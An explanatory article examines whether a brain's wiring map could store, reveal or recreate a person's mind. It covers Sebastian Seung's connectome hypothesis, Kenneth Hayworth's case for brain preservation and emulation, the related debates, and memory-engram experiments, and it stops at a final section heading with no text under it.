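# Is the Brain's Wiring Enough to Recreate a Mind? The Claims of Seung, Hayworth and Koene

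## What did Sebastian Seung mean by "I am my connectome"?

A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and of the synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another. Some neuroscientists think that such a map of one person's brain could hold what makes that person who they are, including their memories and personality. Sebastian Seung, a physicist turned neuroscientist who worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology before moving to Princeton, summed up this idea in a 2010 talk as "I am my connectome". He presented it as a hypothesis that nobody had yet been able to test. Kenneth Hayworth, who promotes the preservation of brains after death, and Randal Koene, whose Carboncopies Foundation works toward computer models of entire brains, have pursued related ideas.

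### Mapping a nervous system

A neuron is a cell with long, branching extensions. It collects signals from other neurons and, when the combined input is strong enough, typically sends an electrical pulse down its output branch, the axon. Jain and Lichtman (2026) describe a relay in which each neuron passes on what it has extracted from its input, often to thousands of partners, until the last neurons make muscles contract. At most synapses, the sending neuron signals chemically by releasing a neurotransmitter, a molecule stored in tiny sacs called vesicles. This makes the receiving neuron more likely to fire (an excitatory synapse) or less likely (an inhibitory one). Synapses also differ in strength, which is how much a signal affects the receiving neuron. The size of a synapse in electron microscope images gives a partial estimate of its strength.

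When Seung gave his talk, biologists had mapped only one complete nervous system, that of *C. elegans*, a roundworm about a millimeter long. According to Scientific American's *The Connectome Debate*, Sydney Brenner and his colleagues began the work in the 1970s and in 1986 published a nearly complete diagram of the worm's 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. Scott Emmons, who later mapped the tail of the male worm, describes the diagram as the first complete set of synaptic connections for any animal.

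The method's speed has changed more than its basic steps. Researchers fix the tissue chemically, cut it into extremely thin slices, photograph each slice in an electron microscope and stack the photographs into a three-dimensional image. A person or a program then traces each neuron in its own color by filling in the cross-section of a branch on one slice, finding the same branch on the next slice, and continuing through the stack until the neuron's shape appears. Vesicles at a point of contact mark a synapse and show which neuron is the sender. The last step is to note which two colors meet at each synapse.

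A connectome can be written as a table with one row and one column per neuron, and each cell gives the number or strength of the synapses from one neuron to another. For the worm, the table has 302 × 302 = 91,204 cells, and 7,000 connections can fill fewer than 8 percent of them. The table doesn't record what any neuron was doing, and the original worm map also lacked synaptic strengths.

Tracing the worm's wiring by hand took more than a dozen years. Cook (2015), in *Sebastian Seung’s Quest to Map the Human Brain*, reports Seung's estimate that one person would need roughly a million years to trace a cubic millimeter of human cortex. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. Since 2006, Seung has devoted much of his work to automating the tracing, using artificial neural networks and, from 2012, an online game called EyeWire in which volunteers trace what the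 software cannot.

### Four claims in one slogan

"I am my connectome" can carry at least four different claims:

1. The storage claim: the wiring holds a person's memories and personality. Neuroscientists call the lasting physical trace of a memory an engram, so on this claim engrams are patterns of synapses.
2. The reading claim: someone could work out what a brain has learned from a static map of its wiring, meaning a record of the structure at one moment, without its activity.
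3. The emulation claim: the map suffices to build a whole brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces a brain's relevant functions by recreating its internal workings.
4. The identity claim: an emulation of a particular person's brain, the goal of what enthusiasts call mind uploading, would be that person.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. Wiring could store memories that nobody ever manages to read, just as an undeciphered script still holds its text. An emulation might run correctly even if its builders could not find a single memory in it. Building it would, however, require knowing how each neuron turns input into output and how synapses change with use, and the storage claim covers neither. Two people could also agree on every physical fact about a perfect emulation and still disagree about whether the original person had survived.

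### The argument of the 2010 talk

In *I am my connectome*, Seung (2010) argued mainly that the connectome stores the information that makes a person who they are. Speaking at TEDGlobal, he had the audience declare that they were more than their genes, then chant "I am my connectome" before most of them knew what a connectome was.

Seung's argument started from neural activity, the signals that travel along neurons and jump between them. He said there was a lot of evidence that this activity encodes thoughts, feelings and perceptions, and also that it can change connections: neurons grow new branches and lose old ones, and synapses appear, disappear, grow or shrink. Experience can therefore alter the connectome, which is why even identical twins have different wiring. The connectome changes slowly over a lifetime, as personal identity does. Neuroscientists have speculated since the nineteenth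 century that connections store memories, and Seung added that they may also encode personality and intellect.

It is well established that experience leaves marks in the wiring, but the idea that those marks store memories is a conjecture. The argument also doesn't rule out equally important marks elsewhere, such as in the molecules inside neurons. Seung told the audience that he had asked them to chant the slogan only so they would remember it, not because it was true. He said nobody knew whether the hypothesis was correct, because no technology had been powerful enough to test it. Zuckerman (2010) repeats this caveat in *TEDGlobal*, a blog account written at the time, so at least some listeners noticed it.

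Seung explained how something as inert as a connectome could be a self by comparing neural activity to the water of a stream and the connectome to the stream bed. The bed steers the water from moment to moment, and the water slowly reshapes the bed. He later told Cook that there are two selves, river and riverbed, and that people identify with the river because it moves.

Cook also describes the kind of case Seung finds compelling. In 1999 Anna Bagenholm, a young doctor, was skiing in Norway when she fell through the ice on a stream and was under it for more than an hour. Her heart stopped and her temperature fell to 57°F (14°C). She recovered, returned to work and skied again. If memories existed only as ongoing brain activity, this near-shutdown should have erased them, so the case is good evidence that memories are stored in a durable physical form. It is weaker evidence that they are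 stored in the wiring in particular, because the proteins in her neurons survived the cold along with the connections.

Seung proposed two tests. The first was to read a memory from a connectome by searching it for chains of neurons that could store a learned sequence, such as a piano sonata. The second was to check whether the connectome survives in a frozen brain, which would test cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that a future civilization will revive them. He reasoned that anyone who believes "I am my connectome" must accept that death is the destruction of the connectome. Dying and freezing both damage the brain. If that damage has erased the connectome, he argued, no future technology could recover the memories, even if it revived the body. If the connectome is intact, cryonics becomes harder to ridicule. But an intact connectome would not show that anyone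 could ever use it, and an erased one would mean the memories are lost only if the connectome is where they are stored.

### What the book added

Seung's book *Connectome: How the Brain's Wiring Makes Us Who We Are* (2012) sorts changes in the brain's wiring into "four R's". Reweighting alters the strength of existing synapses, reconnection creates or eliminates synapses, rewiring grows or removes branches of neurons, and regeneration adds or removes whole neurons. In a passage quoted by The Marginalian (2012), Seung writes that experience affects all four and that genes also guide them, especially as the brain wires itself in infancy and childhood. He therefore considers the connectome theory of why minds differ compatible with the genetic theory, but richer and less deterministic.

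In a Scientific American interview the same year, *The Age of Connectome*, Seung said that putting down one cigarette takes a change in neural activity, whereas giving up smoking for life probably takes a change in the connectome. He acknowledged that nobody knew exactly how the four R's serve learning or memory. He also said that no single connection would account for a personal change. Some pattern of connections presumably would, but no one had ever been able to see one.

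The closing chapters, on cryonics and uploading, are much more cautious than the slogan. Scientific American's *Will You Live Forever or until Your Next Software Release*, which drew on an advance copy, quotes Seung as saying that cryonics is at present "closer to religion than to science". On uploading, Seung worries that a model of neurons and synapses may leave out something essential, because neurons can also influence one another outside synapses. If those interactions matter, a faithful simulation might have to include every atom in the brain, and he calls it absurd even to consider the computing power required.

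The book also considers how anyone could tell whether an upload had succeeded. Outsiders could give it a version of the Turing test in which it has to pass for one particular person. The upload could also compare its present sense of itself with the one it remembers. Neither check would settle the identity claim, since a copy that wrongly took itself for the original would pass both.

A *Scientific American* writer wondered why Seung had not condemned uploading and e-mailed to ask whether he expected it to happen. Seung declined to say. He replied that predictions so far ahead were matters of opinion, and that transhumanists, who hope to overcome human limits through technology, saw him as working for their cause whether or not he believed in it. He was on an advisory board of Hayworth's Brain Preservation Foundation at the time. In the *Age of Connectome* interview, he was blunter about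 the emulation claim, saying that having the genome has not given anyone a simulation of a cell and that simulating a brain is much harder than people think. But he allowed that a connectome arguably brings one closer to simulating a brain than a genome does to simulating a cell.

Reviewers criticized the gap between wiring and function. In *Connectome*, a review for *Times Higher Education*, the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte (2012) pointed out that Seung's thesis is much stronger than "you are your brain". It implies that the dynamics within each neuron, and the spread of neuromodulators (chemicals that change how neurons or whole circuits respond) outside specific synapses, may be inessential to personality and consciousness. Kriegeskorte suspected that the neuron-level map contains too little information if those processes matter, but also too much, because a theory of brain function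 might do better to ignore the exact shape of every branch. He called the move from dead structure to unique minds a "heroic leap of faith", but accepted that the book made a good scientific case for mapping as one route to understanding the brain.

Christof Koch, reviewing the book in *Nature*, noted that biologists had had the worm's connectome for 25 years and were still far from reading its mind. Daniel Levitin wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that one would also need to know the brain's chemical state and the rules by which experience updates connections. These objections weigh heavily against the emulation claim. The storage claim could still be true if the missing chemistry and rules are much the same in everyone and only the wiring differs from person to person. Neither Seung nor his reviewers could show whether that is so.

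### The debate with Movshon

On April 2, 2012, Seung debated New York University neuroscientist J. Anthony Movshon at Columbia University on whether the brain's wiring makes us who we are. *Brain Brawl*, Hutton's recap of the debate, which Seung's EyeWire project republished, summarizes both sides. Seung complained that chasing the next paper and grant makes neuroscientists short-sighted. He argued that tracing every connection was the best way to understand perception and memory, and to find the "connectopathies", or faulty wiring patterns, that he suspected underlie autism and schizophrenia.

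Movshon doubted that connectomes were the right information to gather. A connectome describes the individual cells of one animal, and he wanted to know what is statistically common to the wiring and activity of many brains. This is an argument about research priorities and doesn't challenge the claim "I am my connectome", since Seung was interested in what differs between individuals. More seriously, Movshon objected that seeing the connections does not tell anyone what computation they perform. Work by Todd Sacktor also suggested that molecular switches inside neurons and at synapses help to maintain memories, and connectomics would miss these molecules. A defender of Seung could reply that if the molecules act by keeping synapses strong, and strong synapses are visibly larger, a map could capture the molecules' effect without showing the molecules themselves.

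The two also argued about the worm, whose wiring had already been completely mapped. Movshon said that its connectome "by itself has not explained anything". *The Connectome Debate* counters with the experience of people who work on the animal. Cornelia Bargmann of Rockefeller University, who attended, said that researchers consult the wiring diagrams for every experiment. In the 1980s Martin Chalfie used the diagram and earlier findings to predict which neurons make the worm back away when touched on the head and which make it move forward when touched on the tail. He confirmed the predictions by destroying those cells with a laser. These successes show that a map is an excellent guide to experiments, but not that anyone could have deduced the behavior from the map alone, which was Movshon's point.

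According to NeuroDojo's *Brainbrawl round-up* (2012), Seung blamed the slow progress partly on the difficulty of recording from the worm's neurons. Carl Zimmer, one of the moderators, objected that this should not matter if Seung's hypothesis was true. The objection is fair against the strongest version of the reading claim, but not against a more modest one, in which researchers first learn from recordings how each type of neuron behaves and then interpret a map. NeuroDojo also reported that Seung backed away from his larger claims over the evening and said near the end that all he wanted was to map some connections. Movshon still held his position in a statement for Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *CNS 2016 Debate* (2016). He granted that the form of neural circuits constrains their function, but held that knowing the form alone is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for knowing the function.

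### From mapping to simulation

In 2012 Seung described the people who wanted to simulate brains as more obsessed with science fiction than with science. His tone has since changed, and more brain maps are now available. In October 2024 *Nature* published the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, produced by FlyWire, a project Seung helped to lead. FlyWire counts 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses in it. The Seung Lab's *Welcome to the Connectomic Era* says the lab has handed its image analysis to a company, Zetta AI, and turned to brain function, development and plasticity. It also says that a mouse brain is a thousand times the size of a fly's, and a human brain a thousand times the size of a mouse's.

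Several groups have built simulations from the fly map, using assumptions or fitted values for what the wiring doesn't specify. In The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, from 2025, Seung called this work the start of "an entirely new field, which is connectome-based brain simulation". He said that a map already saves researchers months or years of chasing dead ends, and that simulation would save more. This moves him closer to the emulation claim, at least for flies, but still falls short of claiming that wiring alone is enough. It also has no bearing on whether a simulated person would be the original.

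Seung also has a start-up, Memazing, which Vance (2025) revealed on December 17, 2025, in *Connectome Pioneer Sebastian Seung Is Building A Digital Brain*. The notes to an interview released the same day, Core Memory's *The Next Step Toward Understanding The Nature Of Intelligence* (2025), say the company aims to build digital brains in software from maps of animal brains. They list more energy-efficient AI, help in aligning AI with human intelligence and, perhaps one day, uploadable minds as possible results. This is the show's wording, and the mention of uploading goes further than Seung's own published statements. Memazing appears to have announced no results during 2026. Carboncopies Foundation's *Carboncopies Connect* (2025) counts it among the new ventures close to brain emulation and reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun has publicly supported it. The same newsletter says that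 nobody yet has a validated working model of any brain, even one with a few hundred neurons.

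## Why does Kenneth Hayworth think a preserved brain could be used to recreate a person?

Kenneth Hayworth thinks there is already enough evidence to act on the idea that "I am my connectome", which Seung offered as a hypothesis for others to test. Hayworth is a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, where he images brain tissue with electron microscopes. In 2010 he founded the Brain Preservation Foundation to encourage better ways of storing whole brains. In *Vitrifying the Connectomic Self* (2018), he proposed that hospitals let terminally ill patients choose a procedure that ends their life and preserves their brain, so that people could scan it and run an emulation of it decades or centuries later.

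### From synapses to an emulation

Much of the 2018 paper is a short story about a man with Alzheimer's disease who undergoes the procedure in 2032 and wakes as an emulation in 2098. The scientific argument, mostly in the footnotes and the pages after the story, starts from the premise that the brain stores what it learns mainly in its synapses. Hayworth describes four memory systems: the hippocampus, which records single episodes; the striatum, which learns sequences of actions; the cortex, which gradually takes over knowledge from both; and the amygdala, which attaches emotions to experiences. The best models of all four, he says, rely on lasting increases and decreases in strength at one class of synapse, where the sending neuron releases the neurotransmitter glutamate onto a small bump, or spine, on the receiving neuron. In *An argument for the scientific and technical plausibility of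 mind uploading* (2015), written for *Skeptic* magazine, he also cites an experiment in which shrinking recently enlarged synapses erased a skill that mice had learned.

Hayworth calls this premise a bedrock assumption of neuroscience and quotes textbooks and reviews in support. Some of the quotations support only a weaker claim. One review calls changes in synaptic strength "a primary mechanism" of memory, which allows for other mechanisms. He also counts Seung's untested slogan as expert testimony.

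Hayworth's next premise is that the builders of an emulation could estimate each synapse's strength from its size. They would also need to know how each neuron responds to its input, which depends partly on its ion channels, the proteins that let charged atoms through its membrane. A wiring map doesn't show these channels. Hayworth would identify each neuron's type from its shape, then use the channel densities measured in other neurons of that type. Synapse strengths would then be the main values the builders had to get from the individual brain.

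Such estimates would contain errors, but Hayworth argues that brains tolerate them. Many models of the cortex are attractor networks, in which activity settles into one of several stable patterns even when the input is noisy or incomplete. If a neuron fires at 10 units of input and a remembered pattern supplies 40, the neuron will still fire in an emulation that mistakenly sets its threshold at 15. This reasoning works best when errors are small and independent. If the builders misjudge a whole type of neuron in the same direction, the errors add up instead of canceling.

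Hayworth infers from these premises that a "reasonably accurate" emulation could come from the structural connectome alone, a static map of the wiring with connection strengths estimated from synapse size and no molecular data. In the paper, scientists have discovered this by 2098, so the claim is a forecast. The emulation in the story wakes with a seizure developing and no memory of its past, and vanilla ice cream tastes sour until specialists adjust the settings. Hayworth suggests that a person's own memories would provide many checks for this tuning. But the emulation also produces those memories, so a distorted memory of vanilla could make a wrong setting seem right.

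### If the wiring is not enough

Hayworth expects exceptions. He points to Purkinje cells, large neurons in the cerebellum. A 2014 experiment suggested that one of these cells may store a learned response in its own ion channels. He writes that recovering such memories might require future scanners to add the densities of a few key channel types to the map. Technicians would mark each type by washing stains through the preserved brain. He calls this step the most speculative part of the proposal up to that point.

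This qualification only slightly weakens his case for preservation. Aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation (ASC), the method he favors, should keep most proteins in place along with the wiring. If an emulation turns out to need information about ion channels or receptors, the stored brain should still contain it. Even if wiring alone is not enough, Hayworth can therefore still hold that preservation is worthwhile.

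The broader claim is harder to test, because nobody has a complete list of the molecules that matter. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *What is a Connectome?* says it is an open question which molecular features of synapses and cell nuclei must be preserved for memory and identity to survive. Hayworth asks critics to name crucial information that ASC loses and that nobody could infer from what it keeps. Since the procedure kills the patient, a cautious doctor might reasonably expect its advocates to carry more of the burden of proof.

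### How ASC works

Aurelia Song, who then worked at the company 21st Century Medicine, developed ASC and published it with Greg Fahy in 2015 under the name Robert McIntyre. Song (2026), in *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation*, explains that she was combining two techniques with opposite weaknesses. Neuroscientists could fix a brain almost instantly but could not store it for a century. Cryonics companies could store a brain in deep cold, but their antifreeze chemicals, called cryoprotectants, drew water out of the tissue and crushed it. ASC uses the fixative first, which gives the cryoprotectant time to enter slowly:

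1. A surgeon connects pumps to the arteries that feed the brain of an anesthetized animal and flushes out the blood.
2. The pumps send glutaraldehyde through the blood vessels for about 45 minutes. It bonds proteins to one another in a sturdy mesh, which stops metabolism almost at once and kills the animal.
3. Over about four hours at room temperature, the pumps raise the share of cryoprotectant in the solution to 65 percent.
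4. The team cools the brain to about -135°C. It turns solid like glass, without forming ice crystals, and chemical change practically stops.

To inspect the result, researchers warm the brain, wash out the cryoprotectant and prepare samples for the microscope. Nobody can bring such a brain back to life, because the bonds between its proteins are irreversible. Hayworth envisions reviving the person only as an emulation.

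### What the prize judges inspected

The Brain Preservation Foundation offered a prize, with money pledged by the entrepreneur Saar Wilf, for preserving a whole mammal brain so that every synapse remained intact and traceable for more than 100 years. In 2018, the Foundation's *A technology designed to preserve synapses across the whole brain* announced that 21st Century Medicine had won the $80,000 large-mammal prize with a pig brain, after winning the small-mammal prize with a rabbit brain in 2016. Prisco (2016), in *The Small Mammal Brain Preservation Prize Has Been Won*, names Hayworth and Seung as the two official judges for the rabbit brain, and Song says that both also reviewed the pig brain.

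The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Pig Brain Evaluation Images* describes the inspection. Hayworth watched the pig brain being removed from cold storage, warmed and cut, and saw no ice damage. He then imaged one pseudo-randomly chosen spot in each of four thin sections, along with several other regions. The synapses looked as good as those in ordinary research tissue, and the neurons' branches appeared traceable. The main flaw was abnormal clumps of lipid inside cells, which did not seem to interfere with tracing.

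The four published volumes at the finest resolution add up to about 22,000 cubic micrometers, the volume of a cube about 0.028 millimeters on a side. The claim that ASC preserved the whole brain's connectome is therefore an extrapolation. It is reasonable because the samples came from different places and all looked similar, but small damaged areas elsewhere could have been missed.

The microscope resolves details down to about 6 nanometers, enough to see membranes, synapses and vesicles, but identifying most proteins requires additional molecular probes. The images also cannot show how a neuron would have responded to a signal.

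### The exchange with Kassan

Hayworth's *Skeptic* article responded to Peter Kassan's *Uploading Your Mind Does Not Compute* (2016), published in the same issue. Kassan argued that a brain is not a computer file, that neurons are too numerous and varied to record, and that people know almost nothing about how the brain works. Hayworth replied that neuroscience has detailed computational models at several levels. His main example was ACT-R, a model of human thinking built from if-then rules and stored facts, which predicts people's reaction times and error patterns in many tasks. ACT-R does show that Kassan exaggerated how little is known. But it describes how people think in general, and nobody has derived an ACT-R model from the wiring of a particular brain.

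Kassan also said that slicing a brain would inevitably destroy countless synapses. Hayworth had the stronger argument here, because he had been doing this kind of work on a small scale for years. One type of microscope repeatedly images the surface of a plastic-embedded block of tissue and then strips away a layer as thin as 5 nanometers with an ion beam. Hayworth had also cut tissue into slabs 20 micrometers thick, imaged them separately and joined the images with almost no loss. He estimated that imaging a human brain would take ten years with about 3,000 of the fastest microscopes of 2015, which he admits is absurdly expensive, though not impossible.

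Kassan's last objection was that a computer model can never substitute for the thing it models. Hayworth answered that this depends on what the thing does. Simulated weather doesn't make anyone wet, but a simulated pocket calculator is as useful as a real one because calculators only process information. His argument about consciousness depends on whether the same is true of brains.

### The exchange with Hendricks

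Michael Hendricks, a neuroscientist who studies *C. elegans*, attacked the cryonics industry in *MIT Technology Review* in 2015. Fight Aging!'s *Neuroscientists Are Also Capable of Incoherent Arguments Against Cryonics* reproduces much of his article. Like Koch in his review of Seung's book, Hendricks pointed to the worm, whose wiring map still left out most of the information needed to simulate it. Hayworth answered in *Ken Hayworth's personal response to MIT Technology Review article* that the missing information is general knowledge about the worm's types of neurons and synapses, which experiments on other worms could supply. He questioned whether it would still be impossible, with that knowledge, to tell from one worm's connectome if it had learned to avoid a smell.

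Hendricks replied in the comments that this might be impossible. In one kind of taste learning, a particular form of the insulin receptor moves to a set of synapses, and he recalled no evidence that the wiring or the shape of the synapses changed. As far as he knew, nobody had checked with an electron microscope. This is the most specific counterexample in either exchange, and it is evidence against reading every memory from wiring alone. It is weaker evidence against ASC, because the receptor is a protein and the fixative should hold it in place.

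Hendricks had also written that the presence of a synapse reveals little about what the connection does. Hayworth replied that he thinks a good map of the retina would show whether a given output cell responds to light or to darkness at the center of its field of view. He added that one can copy an artificial neural network by reading off its connection weights, even imprecisely. This comparison makes his case look stronger than it is, because engineers already know everything else about how their network operates.

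Hayworth and Hendricks disagreed most about the chemistry inside neurons. Hendricks argued that its subtle variations do not average out in a large nervous system, because engrams are made of them. This contradicts Hayworth's premise about tolerance for error, and neither man offered a measurement that would settle the matter.

In the comments, Song thought Hendricks and Hayworth were using "connectome" in two senses. Hendricks meant a diagram of which neurons connect, while Hayworth meant everything an expert with complete general knowledge of neurons could infer from detailed electron microscope images. Hendricks accepted that simulating a worm is possible in principle, and Hayworth agreed that nobody should pay $80,000 for preservation without rigorous evidence that at least the connectome survives.

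### Replacing a brain piece by piece

Hayworth argues that an emulation would be conscious. Suppose surgeons replace most of the retina in a person's blind eye with a camera and a chip that sends the same signals to the surviving nerve cells. The person would see with that eye. Now suppose they replace the visual cortex with a simulation that has exactly the same inputs and outputs. If shown a sunset, the person would still report seeing it, because the brain's language areas would receive the same signals as before. Hayworth knows of no special group of neurons for which this would fail. He concludes that if any part of the brain can be replaced without changing the person's experience, the whole brain can be too.

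The philosopher John Searle had described a different possible outcome in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), in which a person's behavior stays the same as chips replace their brain, but their experience shrinks to nothing. Hayworth's thought experiment keeps behavior fixed by design, so a person's report of seeing a sunset cannot rule this out. Replacing the retina is also an easy first step because the rest of the brain is still there to do the seeing, whereas no biological brain remains after the last step.

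David Chalmers answered worries like Searle's in a 1995 paper on "fading qualia". He argued that if experience faded as neurons were replaced, a rational person partway through the replacement would have only faint experiences but sincerely insist that they were vivid. Chalmers found this implausible. His argument makes Searle's outcome look strange but doesn't prove it impossible. Even if Hayworth is right, the argument applies only to a simulation that does exactly what the original neurons did. It gives no reason to think that a scan of a preserved brain would produce one.

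Some people accept gradual replacement of neurons but think that scanning a dead brain would create somebody else. Randal Koene and Keith Wiley call this preference a fallacy in the title of a 2015 paper, where they argue that the two procedures are equivalent for personal identity. Their view is attractive because, if a person survives having one neuron replaced every second, it is hard to name a faster rate at which they would stop surviving. A defender of gradual replacement can answer that many real differences lack a sharp boundary. And even if the two procedures are equivalent, neither might preserve the person.

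### Would it be just a copy?

In *Killed by bad philosophy*, Hayworth (2010) distinguishes a "point of view" self, which experiences the present moment, from a "memory" self, which consists of everything a person has learned, including skills and ways of perceiving. He argues that the memory self is what makes somebody a particular person. As evidence, he cites a type of surgery in which doctors cool the brain to about 10°C and stop the blood flow for up to an hour. Neurons stop communicating, yet patients wake as themselves. Like Anna Bagenholm's recovery, this suggests that a person can survive a pause in brain activity. But the same physical brain starts up again, so the surgery doesn't show that anyone could survive the loss of that brain.

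In *Skeptic*, Hayworth compared a person to software: "A copy of a program is that program, period." He asked Hendricks to imagine that you and an exact copy of you wake in identical rooms, and someone blows up one room at random. Hayworth saw no sense in caring whether the original or the copy dies, since nothing physical distinguishes them. Hendricks answered that each would still prefer not to be the one who dies, and that this preference doesn't require believing in a magical life force.

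Philosophers would say that Hayworth's slogan confuses a type with its instances. Two laptops can run the same program, but they are still two laptops, and destroying one is a loss even if the other works perfectly. If a scan left the original alive, there would be two people with different futures, and the copy's existence would be a poor reason to kill the original. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit suggested a way to accept this and still value the copy. Hayworth's proposal needs little more than Parfit's argument that what matters in survival is the continuation of one's memories and character, which can happen even when the survivor is not strictly the same person.

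By 2018 Hayworth had softened his position. He wrote that there is probably no definitive answer, because nobody agrees on a definition of identity, and that patients should be free to decide for themselves. One of the Foundation's advisers, writing in Conscious Entities' *Brain Preservation Prize* (2018), praised the pig result but doubted that such research would ever let the preserved self survive.

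### Nectome and the Foundation's current position

Song later co-founded Nectome, a company that wants to sell brain preservation. In April 2018, the MIT Media Lab ended a subcontract with the company after *MIT Technology Review* described how Nectome promoted its technology. By then, Nectome had raised more than $200,000 in deposits, according to *MIT Ends Contract With Nectome, the 100% Fatal Brain Freeze Startup* (Korosec, 2018). The Brain Preservation Foundation said at the time that it did not support offering ASC to patients, because one successful laboratory demonstration could not establish the quality control a medical procedure needs.

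The original method also has a legal problem because it must begin while the patient is alive. Song says she spent nine years adapting it. In the new version, a terminally ill client swallows the drugs for a medically assisted death, and the team starts surgery once the client is legally dead. The team has about 12 minutes before changes in the blood vessels prevent the fixative from reaching the whole brain. In a pig, the surgery took four and a half minutes and the tissue appeared traceable. Andrew Critch, cofounder of a grant-making fund, watched Song preserve a rat five minutes after its heart stopped. He selected slices of its brain at random and had an outside laboratory image them. He judged the brain traceable and recommended a $550,000 investment in Nectome.

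The results in people are worse. The best-preserved whole human brain Song has produced came from a man whose body she reached about 90 minutes after death. Hayworth reviewed the images and does not think the brain is traceable. Nectome has nevertheless begun selling preservations in advance. *Nectome*, Harms's account of a 2026 visit to the company, gives an early price of $20,000. Harms, who bought two preservations, attributes the price partly to severe uncertainty about whether the business will succeed.

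Nectome has asked Hayworth to take a large part in certifying its procedure. He would then be an advocate of brain preservation, a judge of the prize and an assessor of a commercial service. Outsiders can check some of his judgments, because the Foundation released the prize images and the raw data.

The Brain Preservation Foundation now plans to accredit companies. Under the draft in its *Setting standards for brain preservation quality*, a company would first have to prove its method on large animals or donated human brains. For each client, it would then have to show that the preservative reached all parts of the brain, examine small biopsies and let the Foundation publish the results. The Foundation has no legal power to enforce these requirements. It calls traceable wiring a minimum standard because receptor types and other molecular details may also matter.

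## Can a memory be read from a static map of the brain?

Seung proposed testing whether memories can be read from a connectome by looking for the memory of a piano sonata in one. His test assumes that the brain stores a learned sequence of movements as a chain of neurons, each with a strong synapse onto the next. When the first neuron fires, activity runs down the chain, and each neuron triggers its own movement. If so, anyone who found the chain in a connectome could predict the order in which its neurons fire without recording from them.

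### Unscrambling a chain

A researcher might label five neurons A to E as they turn up in the images, then find four strong synapses between them: A to E, B to D, C to A, and E to B. No strong synapse leads into C, so the chain must start there. Following the synapses from C gives a predicted firing order of C, A, E, B, D. Five neurons can fire in 120 orders, so a random guess would be right less than 1 percent of the time. If recordings from the living animal show the predicted order, that is good evidence that the researcher has read real information from the map.

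In real brain tissue, chains also arise by chance. If 1,000 neurons were wired at random, with a 1 percent chance of a synapse from any one neuron to any other, they would contain about 10 million chains of five neurons. Finding a chain is therefore weak evidence of a memory unless the researcher has specified in advance which neurons should form the chain and how strong its links should be.

To identify the piece of music from a correct prediction, the researcher must also know which finger each neuron moves, either by tracing the wiring out to the muscles or from experiments on other brains. The order could also be innate, so a convincing test would compare animals that had learned different sequences. A failed prediction would be hard to interpret too, because the brain might store sequences in some other way, or tracing errors might have hidden the chain.

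The zebra finch offers a realistic version of the test, since it learns one song and keeps it for life. According to one theory, neurons in a brain region called HVC fire one after another in a chain, which sets the song's timing and drives a second region that shapes the sound. In Brain Inspired's *BI 227 Decoding Memories* (2025), a recorded panel of connectome researchers, one panelist imagined a program that would turn microscope images of the song pathway into an MP3 of the bird's song. Another called the songbird one of the easiest targets available, but guessed that the chain would turn out not to exist.

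### Switching memories on and off

Most of the direct evidence that synapses store memories comes from experiments that manipulate them. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, trace the recent surge in engram research to a 2012 experiment by Xu Liu, Steve Ramirez and colleagues. The team altered mice so that neurons active during a chosen period would make a light-sensitive protein. They then gave the mice foot shocks in one chamber, and the protein tagged the neurons in part of the hippocampus that were active at the time. When the team later shone light on the tagged neurons in a different chamber, where nothing bad had happened, the mice froze in fear.

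That experiment identified cells, but in 2015 Akiko Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues studied memory at the level of synapses, in work Hayworth cited in *Skeptic*. Their mice learned to balance on a rotating rod while a molecular probe tagged spines in the motor cortex that had recently grown. The researchers then used blue light to shrink the tagged spines, and the mice lost much of their new skill. Shrinking spines that had grown during a different motor task did not cause this loss.

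*Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (Abraham, Jones and Glanzman, 2019) reviews similar results for fear. In one experiment, researchers taught animals to fear the stimulation of a pathway that carries sound signals to the amygdala. Weakening the pathway's synapses removed the fear, and strengthening them again restored it. In another, two memories shared many neurons, and changing the synapses of one memory left the other intact. This selective effect makes it hard to argue that synapses merely keep the cells generally healthy or excitable.

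But showing that a memory needs certain synapses doesn't show that anyone could read it from a map. Cutting a loudspeaker's cable stops the music, although the cable doesn't hold the recording. In all these experiments, the researchers also knew what the animals had learned, and they usually tagged the relevant cells or synapses during the learning. An ordinary preserved brain has no such tags. Its enlarged spines come from a lifetime of experiences, and a single memory may be scattered among them. Researchers at MIT's Picower Institute found evidence that one memory occupies a network spanning many regions of a mammal's brain.

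Writing a memory would be better evidence that scientists understand the code. If they set an untrained animal's synapses to the right strengths, the animal should remember something it never experienced. Abraham and colleagues found very little evidence that anyone can do this. The closest attempt restored a fear that the animals had already learned. On a 2023 panel that Brain Inspired also recorded, Tomás Ryan, an engram researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested that the cells researchers now manipulate may be only the "vehicles" of the information, and that nobody yet knows which of their features carry it.

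Anthony Zador's laboratory has come closest to reading a memory from a static map. It trained some mice to lick left for a high tone and others to lick left for a low one. In his introduction to the 2023 panel, Hayworth explained that the laboratory could tell which rule a mouse had learned from the strength of its synapses between the auditory cortex and the striatum. This does reveal an individual mouse's training, but it only distinguishes between two possibilities, and Hayworth himself called the task trivial. The researchers measured synaptic strength from electrical responses in slices of brain tissue, and nobody has shown that microscope images alone would have been enough.

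### Is anything else fast enough?

Some advocates of brain preservation try to rule out alternatives to the connectome by arguing that only signaling through it is fast enough to recall a memory. People often recall an old memory in 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and recall involves brain regions that are centimeters apart. A cell takes about a minute to build a medium-sized protein, and signaling molecules take minutes to hours to travel from the nucleus to a synapse. Electrical signals cross a synapse in milliseconds.

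The argument counts against any theory in which a neuron has to make or transport molecules during recall, but not against theories in which the molecules are already in place. For example, a neuron could adjust the number of its ion channels over several days after learning. When a signal arrived a year later, those channels would alter the neuron's response within milliseconds. The signal would still travel through the connectome, but part of the memory would be in the channels, and a wiring map would not show it. The argument therefore supports the view that the wiring is necessary for recall, but does not show that the wiring holds all the stored information.

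### Storage beyond the synapse

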